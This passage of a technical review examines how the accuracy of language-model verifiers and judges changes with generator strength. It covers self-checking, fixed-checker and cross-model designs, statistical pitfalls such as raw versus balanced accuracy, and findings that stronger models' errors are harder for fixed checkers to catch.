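
Raw verifier accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is

pT + (1 − p)(1 − F).

A verifier's accuracy moves towards T, the rate at which it accepts correct answers, as correct answers become more common, and towards its error detection rate as they become rarer. Accuracy therefore rises with the share of correct answers if the verifier is lenient and falls if it is strict.

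| Generator accuracy | Lenient verifier (T = 0.9, F = 0.5) | Strict verifier (T = 0.5, F = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 54% |

Many real verifiers are lenient, so their raw accuracy tends to rise as generators improve, even if the verifiers get no better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

Balanced accuracy is 70% for both verifiers in every row. It equals (1 + T − F)/2, so it carries the same information as T − F, which statisticians call Youden's J. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) show that the choice between raw and balanced accuracy can change which judge scores higher. They compared two judges on 1,000 examples, 8.3% of which violated a safety rule. The first judge caught 76% of violations and cleared 85% of the acceptable responses, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge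 had higher raw accuracy (90% against 85%), but the first had higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%). With the same catch and clearance rates, the first judge would also have higher raw accuracy if violations made up more than about 27% of the examples.

Balanced accuracy also has drawbacks. The lenient and strict verifiers above get the same score and are equally good at choosing between two answers, but they perform very differently as filters. With a generator that is right half the time, the lenient one raises accuracy by 14.3 points and the strict one by 33.3, although the strict one also discards half of the correct answers. A change in T can also be offset by a change in F, leaving balanced accuracy the same. And balanced accuracy still varies with the difficulty of the problems if T and F do.

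Another remedy is to test the verifier on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, which makes raw and balanced accuracy the same. Zhou and colleagues draw four of each per problem where possible, and otherwise use more of the other kind to reach eight. A balanced sample removes the effect of p on raw accuracy, but it also removes the effect of p on precision, which becomes T/(T + F) for every generator. To predict the gain in practice, a researcher has to put the generator's real accuracy back into the formula.

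Balancing right and wrong answers within each problem also changes how much each problem's errors count. Suppose the generator is wrong on 10% of attempts at an easy problem and 90% of attempts at a hard one, and the verifier accepts 30% of the wrong answers to the easy problem and 60% of those to the hard one. In ordinary use, with equal attempts at both, 90% of errors come from the hard problem and F is 57%. With equal numbers of errors from both, F is 45%. Collot and colleagues also raise the practical objections that discarding examples wastes expensive labels and duplicating the rarer kind distorts the test set. Asking the judge which of two answers is better avoids the imbalance.

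### Harder problems or subtler errors

The mix of errors can shift by difficulty as well as by type. A stronger generator solves most of the easy problems, so its remaining errors tend to be on hard ones. If a verifier catches a smaller share of these errors, they may be subtler, or the verifier may struggle with hard problems whichever model answers them.

Suppose two generators each attempt the same 200 easy and 200 hard problems once. The weak generator fails on 120 easy and 180 hard problems. The strong generator fails on 10 easy and 90 hard problems, and the weak generator also fails on all 100 of these. The verifier catches 80% of the weak generator's errors on easy problems and 40% on hard ones. In one version of the example, it catches the strong generator's errors at the same rates. In the other, the strong generator's errors are subtler, and the verifier catches 70% of them on easy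 problems and 30% on hard ones.

| Generator | All wrong answers | Only problems that both failed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 44% |
| Strong, equally subtle errors | 44% | 44% |
| Strong, subtler errors | 34% | 34% |

Without matching, the detection rate falls by 12 points in the first version and 22 in the second. Comparing only the problems that both generators failed eliminates the first drop and reduces the second to 10 points.

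The same issue affects correct answers. A larger share of a stronger generator's correct answers are to hard problems, so without matching, T can fall as the generator gets stronger. If the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers to easy problems and 60% of those to hard ones, T is 84% for the weak generator in the example and 79% for the strong one.

Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers accepted more of the correct answers as problems became easier. For ordinary models, the error detection rate had no clear relation to difficulty, but for two models that reason at length before giving a verdict, both rates improved on easier problems. This comparison pools answers from all the generators, however. Weak generators contribute more of the wrong answers to easy problems, so differences between generators could hide an effect of difficulty.

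In the example, matching discards 200 of the weak generator's 300 errors, including 110 of its 120 errors on easy problems. A verifier working with that generator would mostly be checking errors like the discarded ones. The matched figure shows whether the strong generator's errors are harder to catch on the same problems, but estimating how many of its errors the verifier will miss requires the unmatched figure.

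With repeated sampling, a researcher can compare generators on the problems that every generator fails at least once, as Zhou and colleagues do when they measure error detection. If each problem contributes one wrong answer, a problem that the strong generator fails once in 64 attempts counts as much as one it always fails. T is measured on the problems that every generator solves at least once, which excludes the hardest ones, where the strong generator's advantage is greatest. The error-detection rate and T therefore come from different sets of problems, and a gain calculated from both would describe neither set.

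### Ceilings and floors

A trend is hard to see in a score that is close to its limit. A verifier that accepts 99% of correct answers scores almost the same as one that accepts 97%, although the second rejects three times as many correct answers. This matters for strong generators, because Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers accept almost all of those generators' correct answers.

The maximum score can also change. Saunders and colleagues sometimes score a verifier by how often the answer it picks from N beats a single answer from the same generator. This win rate can't exceed 1 − 1/(2N), or 75% for two answers. If answers are either right or wrong, many comparisons are ties, and their formula implies that the maximum for two answers falls to (1 + p(1 − p))/2, where p is the generator's accuracy. That is 62.5% for a generator that is right half the time, and 54.5% for one that is right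 10% or 90% of the time. A perfect verifier's win rate would therefore rise and then fall as generators improved.

Verifiers can do worse than chance. On hard multiple-choice problems, Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracy below 50%, which they explain by noting that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and accept an answer only if it matches their own. Suppose there are three options and the verifier always chooses a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer and, if the errors are spread evenly, accepts half of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 25%. If that score later rises, part of the gain could come from solving more of the problems, without any improvement in spotting flaws in an argument.

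### How the four designs are affected

In a same-model design, accuracy normally rises with model size, so relative gain can rise even if larger models are no better at separating right from wrong. We therefore can't attribute the rising relative gain in Song and colleagues' results to better verification without also checking T and F. If errors on hard problems are harder to catch, selection can have the opposite effect and make a larger model's self-checking look worse than it would on the problems that a smaller model fails. Balanced samples would stop raw accuracy from drifting, but they wouldn't correct for difficulty.

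Generator accuracy also rises along the row of a fixed-verifier design, and here the scores can contradict each other. Suppose T stays at 0.9 while the error detection rate falls from 70% to 60% to 50% as the generator's accuracy rises from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9. The relative gain then rises from 17% to 38% to 42%, while the gain goes from 15 points to 19 and then to 4, although all three scores describe the same verdicts. The detection rate best shows whether errors are getting past the verifier more often, but matching is necessary before attributing the change to subtler errors.

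In a fixed-answer design, every verifier judges the same answers, so neither p nor problem difficulty can create a trend, though both affect its size. Reducing F from 0.5 to 0.3, with T still at 0.9, raises the gain by 10.7 points if half of the answers are correct, but by only 2.2 points if 90% are. If the researcher reports raw accuracy, the share of correct answers in the benchmark can determine which verifier ranks first, as it did for Collot and colleagues' two judges.

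In a cross-model design, those unequal improvements look like an interaction between verifier and generator, even though the better verifier has the same T and F in every column. Researchers can avoid this by analysing T and F directly. To measure the own-error effect with gain, they should compare verifiers within a column, where the answers are identical, and allow for differences in general verifying ability. Comparisons between columns still need matched problems, and each added generator can shrink the set they all share. Matching generators in pairs keeps more data, but each pair is then compared on a different set of problems.

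## Same-model designs: each model checks its own answers

Same-model measurements are the right ones for a model that trains on answers it has accepted or chooses among its own attempts. According to Song and colleagues, if a model trains on its filtered answers, its accuracy should rise by at least the verification gain, minus any accuracy it loses by imitating those answers imperfectly.

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, tried this with Google's Gemma 3 models on Knights and Knaves. In these logic puzzles, the solver has to work out which characters are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. Each model wrote several solutions per puzzle and judged each solution several times. The researchers discarded solutions with split verdicts, then trained the model to prefer the solutions it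 had accepted over those it had rejected. The 4B model's accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7%, compared with 46.6% with true labels instead of the model's verdicts. The 1B model's accuracy rose only from 7.8% to 8.4%. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model needs about 30% accuracy on these puzzles before its verdicts are useful for training, although the jump from 1B to 4B is too large to locate a threshold.

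A single measurement covers only the first round of training. When Song and colleagues ran more rounds with Qwen-1.5 models of 7B to 72B, the gain fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. In the 7B model, Pass@K also fell for large K, because the model converged on wrong answers that it kept accepting. Pass@K still fell when they used the 72B model as the verifier, but not when they filtered with the true answers.

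The design is much less informative about checking ability itself. Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught errors least often in its own responses, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's responses, so those errors may have been harder to catch. Answering and checking abilities can also develop separately within one model. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* that training models to write better answers did not make them correspondingly better at checking those answers, whereas training them to check did improve their answers.

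### Relative gain and training compute

Song and colleagues published the founding study of self-checking and scale in December 2024. They tested seven families of models: Qwen-1.5, Qwen-2, Qwen-2.5, Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Yi-1.5. They used only base models, which have not had the further training that turns them into assistants, because that training could obscure the effect of scale. Each model wrote 128 answers to each of 1,320 questions from GSM8K and 5,000 from the harder MATH benchmark, and judged each answer once.

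The researchers compared several ways of asking a model to judge answers. In multiple-choice verification, the score is the probability the model assigns to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In chain-of-thought verification, the model writes a justification of up to 50 words and then gives either a yes-or-no verdict or a mark from 1 to 10. In a tournament, the model compares answers two at a time and the winners advance.

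The Qwen-1.5 family has the most model sizes. The table shows its GSM8K results for chain-of-thought scoring, keeping answers that scored at least 8, and for multiple-choice verification, keeping the top fifth of answers to each question.

| Model | Accuracy | Gain, marks | Relative gain, marks | Gain, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% | −1.4 |
| 1.8B | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% | 2.7 |
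| 4B | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% | 4.6 |
| 7B | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% | 7.4 |
| 14B | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% | −5.6 |
| 32B | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% | −2.0 |
| 72B | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% | 4.8 |

With chain-of-thought marks, relative gain rises with training compute. Song and colleagues conjecture that it rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, at a rate that differs between model families. They call the rise monotonic, although in these results the 7B model has a lower relative gain than the 4B model. The gain itself shows no clear trend from 4B upwards. With multiple-choice verification, two of the larger models do worse than with no filtering.

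The pattern also appeared at two other sampling temperatures (which control how random the answers are), except in one model at the higher temperature. It was less reliable in models with assistant training. The Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5 versions did not show it. The Llama-2 versions did, but there were only three.

Song and colleagues also report that the smallest models cannot improve themselves, naming Qwen-1.5-0.5B, Qwen-2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B. Their figures support this best for Qwen-1.5-0.5B, whose gain was negative under six of the eight combinations of method and cut-off. Qwen-2-0.5B gained as much as 4.6 points with multiple choice, but all three models gained less than one point with chain-of-thought marks.

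Two details of the set-up could affect the trend. First, the researchers used only one verdict per answer, and an inconsistent verifier does worse this way than if they averaged several. In a follow-up on Qwen-1.5, the larger models usually repeated the same verdict on the same answer, so averaging might help small models more and flatten the trend. Second, the prompts told the verifier to reject answers that lacked a required closing phrase, so some of the gain may come from catching formatting failures. The 7B and 14B models did produce such failures before their first round of training.

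### How much of the rise could come from accuracy alone

As the gain formulas showed, relative gain can rise with the generator's accuracy even if the verifier accepts the same shares of right and wrong answers. The published figures allow a rough test of how much this matters. Let R be T/F, the verifier's TPR divided by its FPR. On a problem that the model solves with probability p,

relative gain = p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1)).

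When R is close to 1, as it seems to be here, this is roughly p(R − 1). If R is the same on every problem, the average relative gain is roughly proportional to average accuracy, even when some problems are much harder than others. A model with the same R but twice the accuracy should therefore have about twice the relative gain.

The last column below applies this rule to the chain-of-thought marks, multiplying the smallest model's relative gain by the ratio of the two accuracies.

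| Family | Models | Accuracy | Relative gain | Expected from accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 | 0.5B → 72B | 11% → 75% | −0.1% → 15.0% | Below zero |
| Qwen-2 | 0.5B → 72B | 26% → 82% | 1.6% → 14.3% | 4.9% |
| Llama-2 | 7B → 70B | 12% → 48% | 0.4% → 12.2% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3 | 8B → 70B | 46% → 74% | 6.2% → 13.2% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8B → 70B | 49% → 72% | 7.0% → 12.7% | 10.2% |
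| Yi-1.5 | 6B → 34B | 56% → 74% | 6.6% → 16.7% | 8.8% |

Accuracy alone could explain a little over half of the rise in Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, between a tenth and a quarter of it in Llama-2, Yi-1.5 and Qwen-2, and none of it in Qwen-1.5. Most of the rise in the last four families therefore needs another explanation, such as models getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The answer changes if we leave out the smallest models, which could barely verify. From Qwen-2-1.5B to Qwen-2-72B, relative gain rose from 10.0% to 14.3%, but the change in accuracy alone would have raised it to 16.7%. Relative gain also fell short of what accuracy alone would predict from Yi-1.5-9B to 34B and from Qwen-1.5-4B to 32B. But it rose much faster than accuracy from Qwen-1.5-32B to 72B and from Llama-2-13B to 70B. A few jumps in discrimination fit the evidence at least as well as steady improvement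 with compute does.

We can check this by calculating how much filtering multiplies the overall odds of a correct answer. For Qwen-1.5, from the smallest model to the largest, the multipliers are 1.00, 1.04, 1.09, 1.08, 1.08, 1.09 and 1.14, which again shows a plateau between 4B and 32B. Uneven problem difficulty pulls these multipliers towards 1. The first test has a different weakness, which is that filtering can't improve results on problems a model always solves. Larger models have more of those problems, so the first test may understate how much their discrimination improved.

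Comparing relative gains between verification methods is even riskier, because the published figures seem to be calculated differently. For the Qwen, Llama-2 and Yi models, the multiple-choice figures equal the average gain divided by the average room for improvement. The chain-of-thought figures do not, as we would expect if they are averages of each problem's ratio. Qwen-1.5-72B gains 4.8 points with multiple choice (keeping the top 30%) and 3.6 with chain-of-thought yes-or-no verdicts, yet its published relative gains are 19% and 22%. Calculating the second figure the same way as the first gives 14%.

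### Three trends in one grid

Larger models may be better at checking even when R plateaus, because their errors may also be harder to catch. Song and colleagues examined this by changing either the generator or the verifier while keeping the other fixed. The table gives the gain, in percentage points, for each pairing of Qwen-2 models on GSM8K with chain-of-thought marks.

| Verifier ↓ / Generator → | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
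|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.4 | −3.1 |
| 1.5B | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 7B | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 72B | 21.6 | 15.1 | 5.3 | 2.3 |

The same-model gains, on the diagonal, are 0.6, 2.8, 2.0 and 2.3. The gain rises down every column as the verifier gets larger, and generally falls along each row as the generator gets larger. The smallest verifier lowers the largest generator's accuracy by 3.1 points.

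From 1.5B to 72B, the gain on the diagonal falls by only half a point, which hides the larger effects of upgrading the verifier and generator separately. Upgrading the verifier first raises the gain by 12.4 points, and upgrading the generator then lowers it by 12.9. In the other order, upgrading the generator lowers the gain by 2.1 points, and upgrading the verifier then raises it by 1.6. As in the earlier example of interaction, the effect attributed to each upgrade depends on the order.

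Some of the decline along the rows also occurs because a more accurate generator leaves less room for improvement. With the 0.5B model's answers, the 72B verifier multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.6. The same multiplier would have given a gain of 10.3 points on the 72B model's answers, but the actual gain was 2.3 points, a multiplier of 1.2. Rising generator accuracy therefore explains about 11 of the 19 points by which the gain fell, and weaker discrimination would explain the other 8. This split is approximate because the questions vary in difficulty.

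In Llama-2, the effect of generator accuracy on the gain masks the decline instead. The generators' accuracies run from 12% to 48%, a range in which higher accuracy tends to increase the gain. The 70B verifier gained 4.5, 5.0 and 3.4 points on answers from the 7B, 13B and 70B models, and the 7B verifier's small gain rose slightly as the generator grew. But the odds multiplier falls for all three verifiers as the generator grows, from 1.46 to 1.31 to 1.15 for the 70B verifier. This supports the view that larger generators' errors are harder to catch, even where the gain doesn't fall.

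### Parameter count or ability

Not all of the more recent same-model studies find that self-checking improves with size. In *SIEVE*, Kim tested six assistant-trained models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma4 families, with 2 to 31 billion parameters. Asking a model to check its own GSM8K answers did not raise accuracy for any of them, and it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy by 15.5 points. The clear losses were among the smaller models, so size may still matter, but Kim argues that reliability is not a simple function of scale. Lu and colleagues also found that self-verification does not always help (see the section on own errors).

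*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tests whether a model's verdict on its own answer is a useful measure of confidence. Five models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Each model then judged whether its answer was correct, and the probability it gave to "True" rather than "False" was the answer's confidence score. The table shows how well these scores rank correct answers above wrong ones, measured by AUC (0.50 is chance).

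| Model | ARC accuracy | ARC AUC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 27.9% | 0.53 | 26.5% | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 27.8% | 0.46 | 40.1% | 0.49 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 49.2% | 0.77 | 43.9% | 0.55 |
| Phi-2 | 53.4% | 0.76 | 46.8% | 0.61 |
| Qwen-7B | 60.2% | 0.89 | 52.9% | 0.67 |

Phalod finds no simple relation between self-checking and parameter count. Self-checking improves from Qwen-1.5B to Qwen-7B, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, the largest model, does worse than chance on both sets. Self-checking follows task accuracy much more closely. On TruthfulQA, the models rank in the same order by AUC as by accuracy, and on ARC only Qwen-1.5B and Phi-2, whose AUCs are almost equal, swap places.

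This does not contradict a rise with scale if scale means ability at the task. But only five models were tested. Each gave one answer per question, so part of the AUC may come from recognizing easy questions rather than wrong answers. The DeepSeek model may also have been at a disadvantage, because its training encourages long written reasoning and the test scored fixed answer options and a one-word verdict.

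The wording of the question can also change the trend. On TruthfulQA, the AUC rises by 0.12 from Qwen-1.5B to Qwen-7B with the default prompt, but by only 0.05 with a prompt that asks the model to audit the answer. Only the smaller model gained from the audit prompt.

Phalod also compared the verdicts with a signal that takes less compute, the probability the model gave to an answer when choosing it. For Qwen-7B on TruthfulQA, one version of this signal had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for self-checking. On ARC, self-checking had the higher AUC, at 0.89 compared with 0.75. A better-than-chance verdict may therefore add little to the model's answer probabilities.

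### A larger shortfall in the stronger model

Jain concludes in *The Self-Verification Cliff* that more capable models fall further short in selecting correct answers from their own attempts, which seems to run against the trend that Song and colleagues found. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash both wrote eight answers to each of 86 problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, and then chose among their own. GPT-5.4-mini had a correct answer among the eight on 54.7% of problems and chose a correct one on 41.9%, a selection shortfall of 12.8 points. Of the two models, the stronger generator had the larger shortfall.

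A larger shortfall can also mean that there was more to recover. GPT-5.4-mini recovered 36% of its headroom, the difference in accuracy between choosing at random and choosing perfectly, while Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. GPT-5.4-mini's 12.8-point shortfall is the remaining 64% of its headroom, so its headroom was 20 points and its accuracy on a single attempt was about 35%.

The interpretation depends on which model is the stronger generator, which Jain does not name in the abstract. If it is Gemini-3.5-flash, that model had more than 22 points of headroom and recovered the larger share of it, but still had the larger shortfall. Judged by the share recovered, this would reverse the conclusion that selection gets worse with capability. If GPT-5.4-mini is the stronger generator, the weaker model did better on both measures.

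Neither case would be strong evidence of a scaling trend, because the models come from different companies and differ in more than ability. The numbers are also small. GPT-5.4-mini's whole shortfall is 11 problems, and seven percentage points of its headroom is about one problem. The result does show that a current model can miss much of the benefit of repeated sampling when it has to choose among its own answers.

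### Puzzles and facts

Whether self-checking helps also depends on the task, and models do not always benefit when answers are theoretically easy to check. Checking a completed Sudoku is computationally easy, while solving large ones is believed to be very hard. Song and colleagues gave their models 288 small puzzles on a four-by-four grid. Qwen-2-72B solved 8.8% of them on a typical attempt, and filtering added 17.0 points, almost tripling its accuracy. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing. Large size did not guarantee a gain, since Llama-3.1-70B gained 5.5 points while Llama-3-70B lost 0.8. Song and colleagues suggest that most models had seen examples of checking mathematical solutions during training, but not of checking Sudoku grids.

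They expected little benefit on factual questions, because a model that doesn't know the answer may have no other way to check it. On 3,610 factual questions from Natural Questions, multiple-choice verification raised no model's accuracy by as much as one point and lowered it for several. Among the Qwen-2 models, accuracy rose with model size from 6.5% to 41.5%, while the gain from verification stayed between −0.1 and 0.8 points.

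Davidson and colleagues did find a gap for facts, but only at some levels of exposure. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight models from four families on ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it. The gap appeared mainly at intermediate amounts of training, because models with too little training could do neither and those with enough could usually do both. It reappeared when the researchers continued training the models on unrelated facts, because recall faded faster than recognition.

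GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same three stages on real facts. Both models did best on share prices, which get wide coverage, followed by basketball scores and then lottery numbers. They were also further through the stages on more recent events than on older ones. Larger models learned the invented facts faster, so the trend with scale may depend on the facts chosen. A larger model might be the first to show a gap on a rare fact but the first to close the gap on a common one.

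The two studies also measure different things. Davidson and colleagues mostly gave every model the same correct and incorrect statements to judge, rather than the model's own answers, so the verification results come from a fixed-answer design. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones. If those rates also held for its own answers, keeping only the ones it accepted would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. But the model presumably finds its own scores plausible, so it may accept far more of its own errors. The small gains on Natural Questions are consistent with that, although they could also arise if the models knew most of the facts either well or not at all.

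## Fixed-verifier designs: one checker, stronger generators

A fixed-verifier design keeps the checker the same, so a fall in error detection must come from a change in the answers. Such a fall matters most to an organisation that tests a checker once and then keeps using it to review newer models. The result holds only for the checker in the study, and a different one might do much better or worse on the same answers.

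### Fifteen checkers, fifteen generators

Zhou and colleagues in effect ran 15 fixed-verifier studies at once, because each of their 15 models judged answers from all 15. Fourteen are open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other is GPT-4o. The problem set contains 2,347 mathematics problems from eight benchmarks, 1,196 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro, and 901 reasoning problems in ordinary language.

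Each generator answered each problem 64 times, and the verifiers judged a sample of eight of those answers, balanced between correct and incorrect where possible. The verifiers wrote out their reasoning before each verdict. The error detection rates come from problems that every generator got wrong at least once, and the TPRs from problems that every generator solved at least once. For each problem, the researchers randomly picked one answer from each generator, incorrect for the error detection rate and correct for the TPR, and averaged the results of eight such draws.

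On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Error detection fell in all three domains and for nearly all verifiers as generators got stronger. The true positive rate changed much less, staying above 70% in most pairings and approaching 100% for the strongest generators. Song and colleagues had found a similar decline in verification gain along the rows of their Qwen-2 grid.

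Verifiers accepting more of a strong generator's answers, whether right or wrong, could explain only part of this pattern. Qwen2.5-72B also got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Even if its TPR had risen from 70% to 100% between the two generators, the difference between its TPR and FPR would have fallen from 38 points to 17.

The decline in error detection persisted when Zhou and colleagues told the verifier to solve the problem first, when they told it to grade the answer step by step, and when they repeated the test with the much larger Qwen3-235B. Two verifiers that reason at length before giving a verdict also caught fewer errors from stronger generators.

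### Why the errors get past

Zhou and colleagues suggest that weak generators make visible mistakes, while strong generators make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. In one example, two people each choose one of the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. Llama-3.1-8B correctly classed 2 plus an odd prime as odd, but later counted that case as even and got a probability of 1. Qwen2.5-72B, the verifier, detected the contradiction and computed the right answer, 13/18. GPT-4o omitted the case where both people choose 2, and its otherwise sound calculation gave 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this answer, although it had computed 13/18 when checking Llama's.

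To test the explanation more widely, the researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to check 98,782 wrong answers for surface errors, meaning contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers. These errors became less common as generators improved. However, GPT-4.1-mini is also a fixed checker, so it may have missed more of the surface errors in stronger models' answers. A more direct test would measure detection separately for answers with and without surface errors.

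Harder problems are a less likely explanation, because the comparison uses matched problems and because ordinary verifiers' error detection did not rise or fall with difficulty, at least when all the generators were pooled. Difficulty has a much clearer effect on whether verifiers accept correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the study's false rejection rate was 49.0% in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

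Errors in the answer key could also cause a decline. If the key marks a strong generator's correct answer as wrong, a verifier that accepts the answer appears to have missed an error. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which 16.4% of the answers marked wrong for one model were correct. If the same were true of Qwen3-32B's answers, and Qwen2.5-72B had accepted all of the mislabelled ones, its detection rate on real errors would be 20% instead of 17%. Mislabelling could explain the whole drop from 68% only if three quarters of Qwen3-32B's "wrong" answers were right.

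### Harder to catch, but fewer

As a generator improves, a fixed checker can miss a larger share of its errors but let fewer through in total, because the generator makes fewer errors. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulated robot arm that has to place a cube in a tray. A fixed vision-language model, Qwen3.8-27B, judges from an image of the result whether the robot succeeded. One common failure is a "hover", in which the arm still holds the cube above the tray floor.

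The researchers compared three versions of the robot's controller. One had no training, one was repeatedly refitted to all of its own attempts, and one was refitted only to attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes. None of the training used the judge's verdicts.

| | Untrained | Refitted to all attempts | Refitted to successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
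| Attempts ending in a hover | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Share of hovers the judge accepts | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Accepted hovers per 100 attempts | 5.0 | 7.2 | 0.9 |

Training on successes made the remaining hovers harder to catch, but it cut the number of accepted hovers by more than 80%. The third row is useful for deciding whether the judge needs replacing, and the fourth for deciding whether the whole system is safe enough.

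The cause is a change in the mix of errors. When the cube is below the tray's rim, the camera cannot see the gap beneath it. The judge accepted 86% of the untrained controller's hovers below the rim and 6% of its other hovers. These rates barely changed for the controller trained on successes, at 90% and 5%, but the share of hovers below the rim rose from 31% to 52%. Applying the judge's acceptance rates for the untrained controller to the trained controller's mix gives an overall acceptance rate of 48%, close to the actual 49% when all runs are pooled.

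The middle column shows that errors can become harder to detect even if the generator does not improve. Acceptance rose by 18.9 points, and 10.3 of those came from refitting to all attempts, which left the success rate unchanged. The exact split is uncertain because the best controller produced only 4 to 15 hovers in each of its 20 runs.

The same distinction applies to language models. Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83% in the comparison above, a factor of 2.6. If those rates held for all the generators' errors, the number of accepted errors would fall only if the stronger generator made fewer than 1/2.6 as many errors as the weaker one. For example, if the weaker generator were wrong half the time, the stronger one would have to be wrong less than about 19% of the time.

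### How much filtering helps each generator

Zhou and colleagues also measured how much each generator gained when GPT-4o filtered its answers. Their main example uses 181 mathematics problems that the 15 models solved 70% to 80% of the time on average. The gain was highest for weak to medium generators. GPT-4o caught many of their errors and accepted most of their correct answers, but it missed most errors from the strongest generators.

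Filtering therefore narrowed the difference in accuracy between some models. Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma2-9B before filtering and 2.5 points more accurate afterwards, so filtering removed about three quarters of the difference. Over the whole problem set in each domain, the reduction was smaller, usually 30% to 50% of the difference between a weaker and a stronger generator.

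Part of this effect would occur even if both models' errors were equally easy to detect, because the same multiplication of the odds raises a percentage less when it is already close to 100%. Suppose the two Gemma models start at 70% and 80.3%, and filtering triples the odds of a correct answer for both. They end at 87.5% and 92.4%, a difference of 4.9 points. For the difference to shrink to 2.5 points, filtering would have to multiply the larger model's odds by 2.2 instead of 3. Under these assumptions, more than half of the narrowing comes from the 100% ceiling, and the rest comes from the larger model's errors being harder to filter out.

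A weaker generator with a good checker can be a sensible choice. On the same 181 problems, Qwen3-4B was right 93.8% of the time alone and 95.4% after GPT-4o filtered its answers. GPT-4o was right 95.2% of the time when it answered the problems itself. It wrote an average of 193 tokens per problem as a checker and 482 as a generator.

### A different checker gives a different trend

The decline is steeper when the fixed verifier is GPT-4o than when it is Qwen2.5-7B, so the two converge as generators improve. With the strongest of the three generators, neither verifier raised accuracy on mathematics by more than about ten points at any difficulty level, so the convergence is not evidence that the cheaper Qwen2.5-7B is a good verifier.

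The benefit of a better verifier also depends on problem difficulty. In the same comparison, GPT-4o's advantage in verification gain was small on the easiest and hardest problems and larger in between. On the easiest problems, both checkers accept nearly all correct answers and there are few errors to remove. On the hardest, even the better checker often cannot solve the problem.

Zhou and colleagues found a related pattern when they compared the balanced accuracy of all 15 verifiers with each verifier's ability to solve the problems. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, it soon levelled off. For example, among problems with average solve rates of 20% to 30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 70%.

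Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their balanced accuracy as verifiers differed by about ten points. Being able to solve a problem is therefore not enough to spot a subtle flaw in another solution to it.

### What else changes between generators

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B differ not only in accuracy but also in developer, size, training data, post-training and writing style. Qwen3-32B is from the same model family as the verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, and Lu and colleagues found that verifiers tend to be more lenient towards related models. This leniency may have exaggerated the drop from 68% to 17%, but it cannot explain the wider pattern, because verifiers from other families also caught fewer errors as generators improved.

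Comparing models within one family removes many of these differences. Zhou and colleagues compared the 2B, 9B and 27B versions of Gemma2, using Qwen3-32B as the verifier. The verifier's balanced accuracy was highest on answers from the 2B model for the easiest problems, the 9B model for medium problems and the 27B model for hard problems. The trend in balanced accuracy across generator sizes can therefore change direction with difficulty, even with one verifier and one family of generators. Balanced accuracy also counts how often the verifier recognises correct answers, so the result on hard problems does not mean that the 27B model's errors are easier to catch there.

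An answer's length can affect a judge's accuracy even when the error stays the same. In the main benchmark of *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, judges chose the better of two answers, one of which contained a planted error. One variant polished both answers, and another made the flawed answer about twice as long. GPT-4o was right on both the plain and the polished version of 90.3% of items, but on both the plain and the lengthened version of only 62.0%. It therefore got at least 28% of items right in the plain version and wrong in the lengthened one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was hardly affected, scoring 93.7% and 92.9% on the same two measures.

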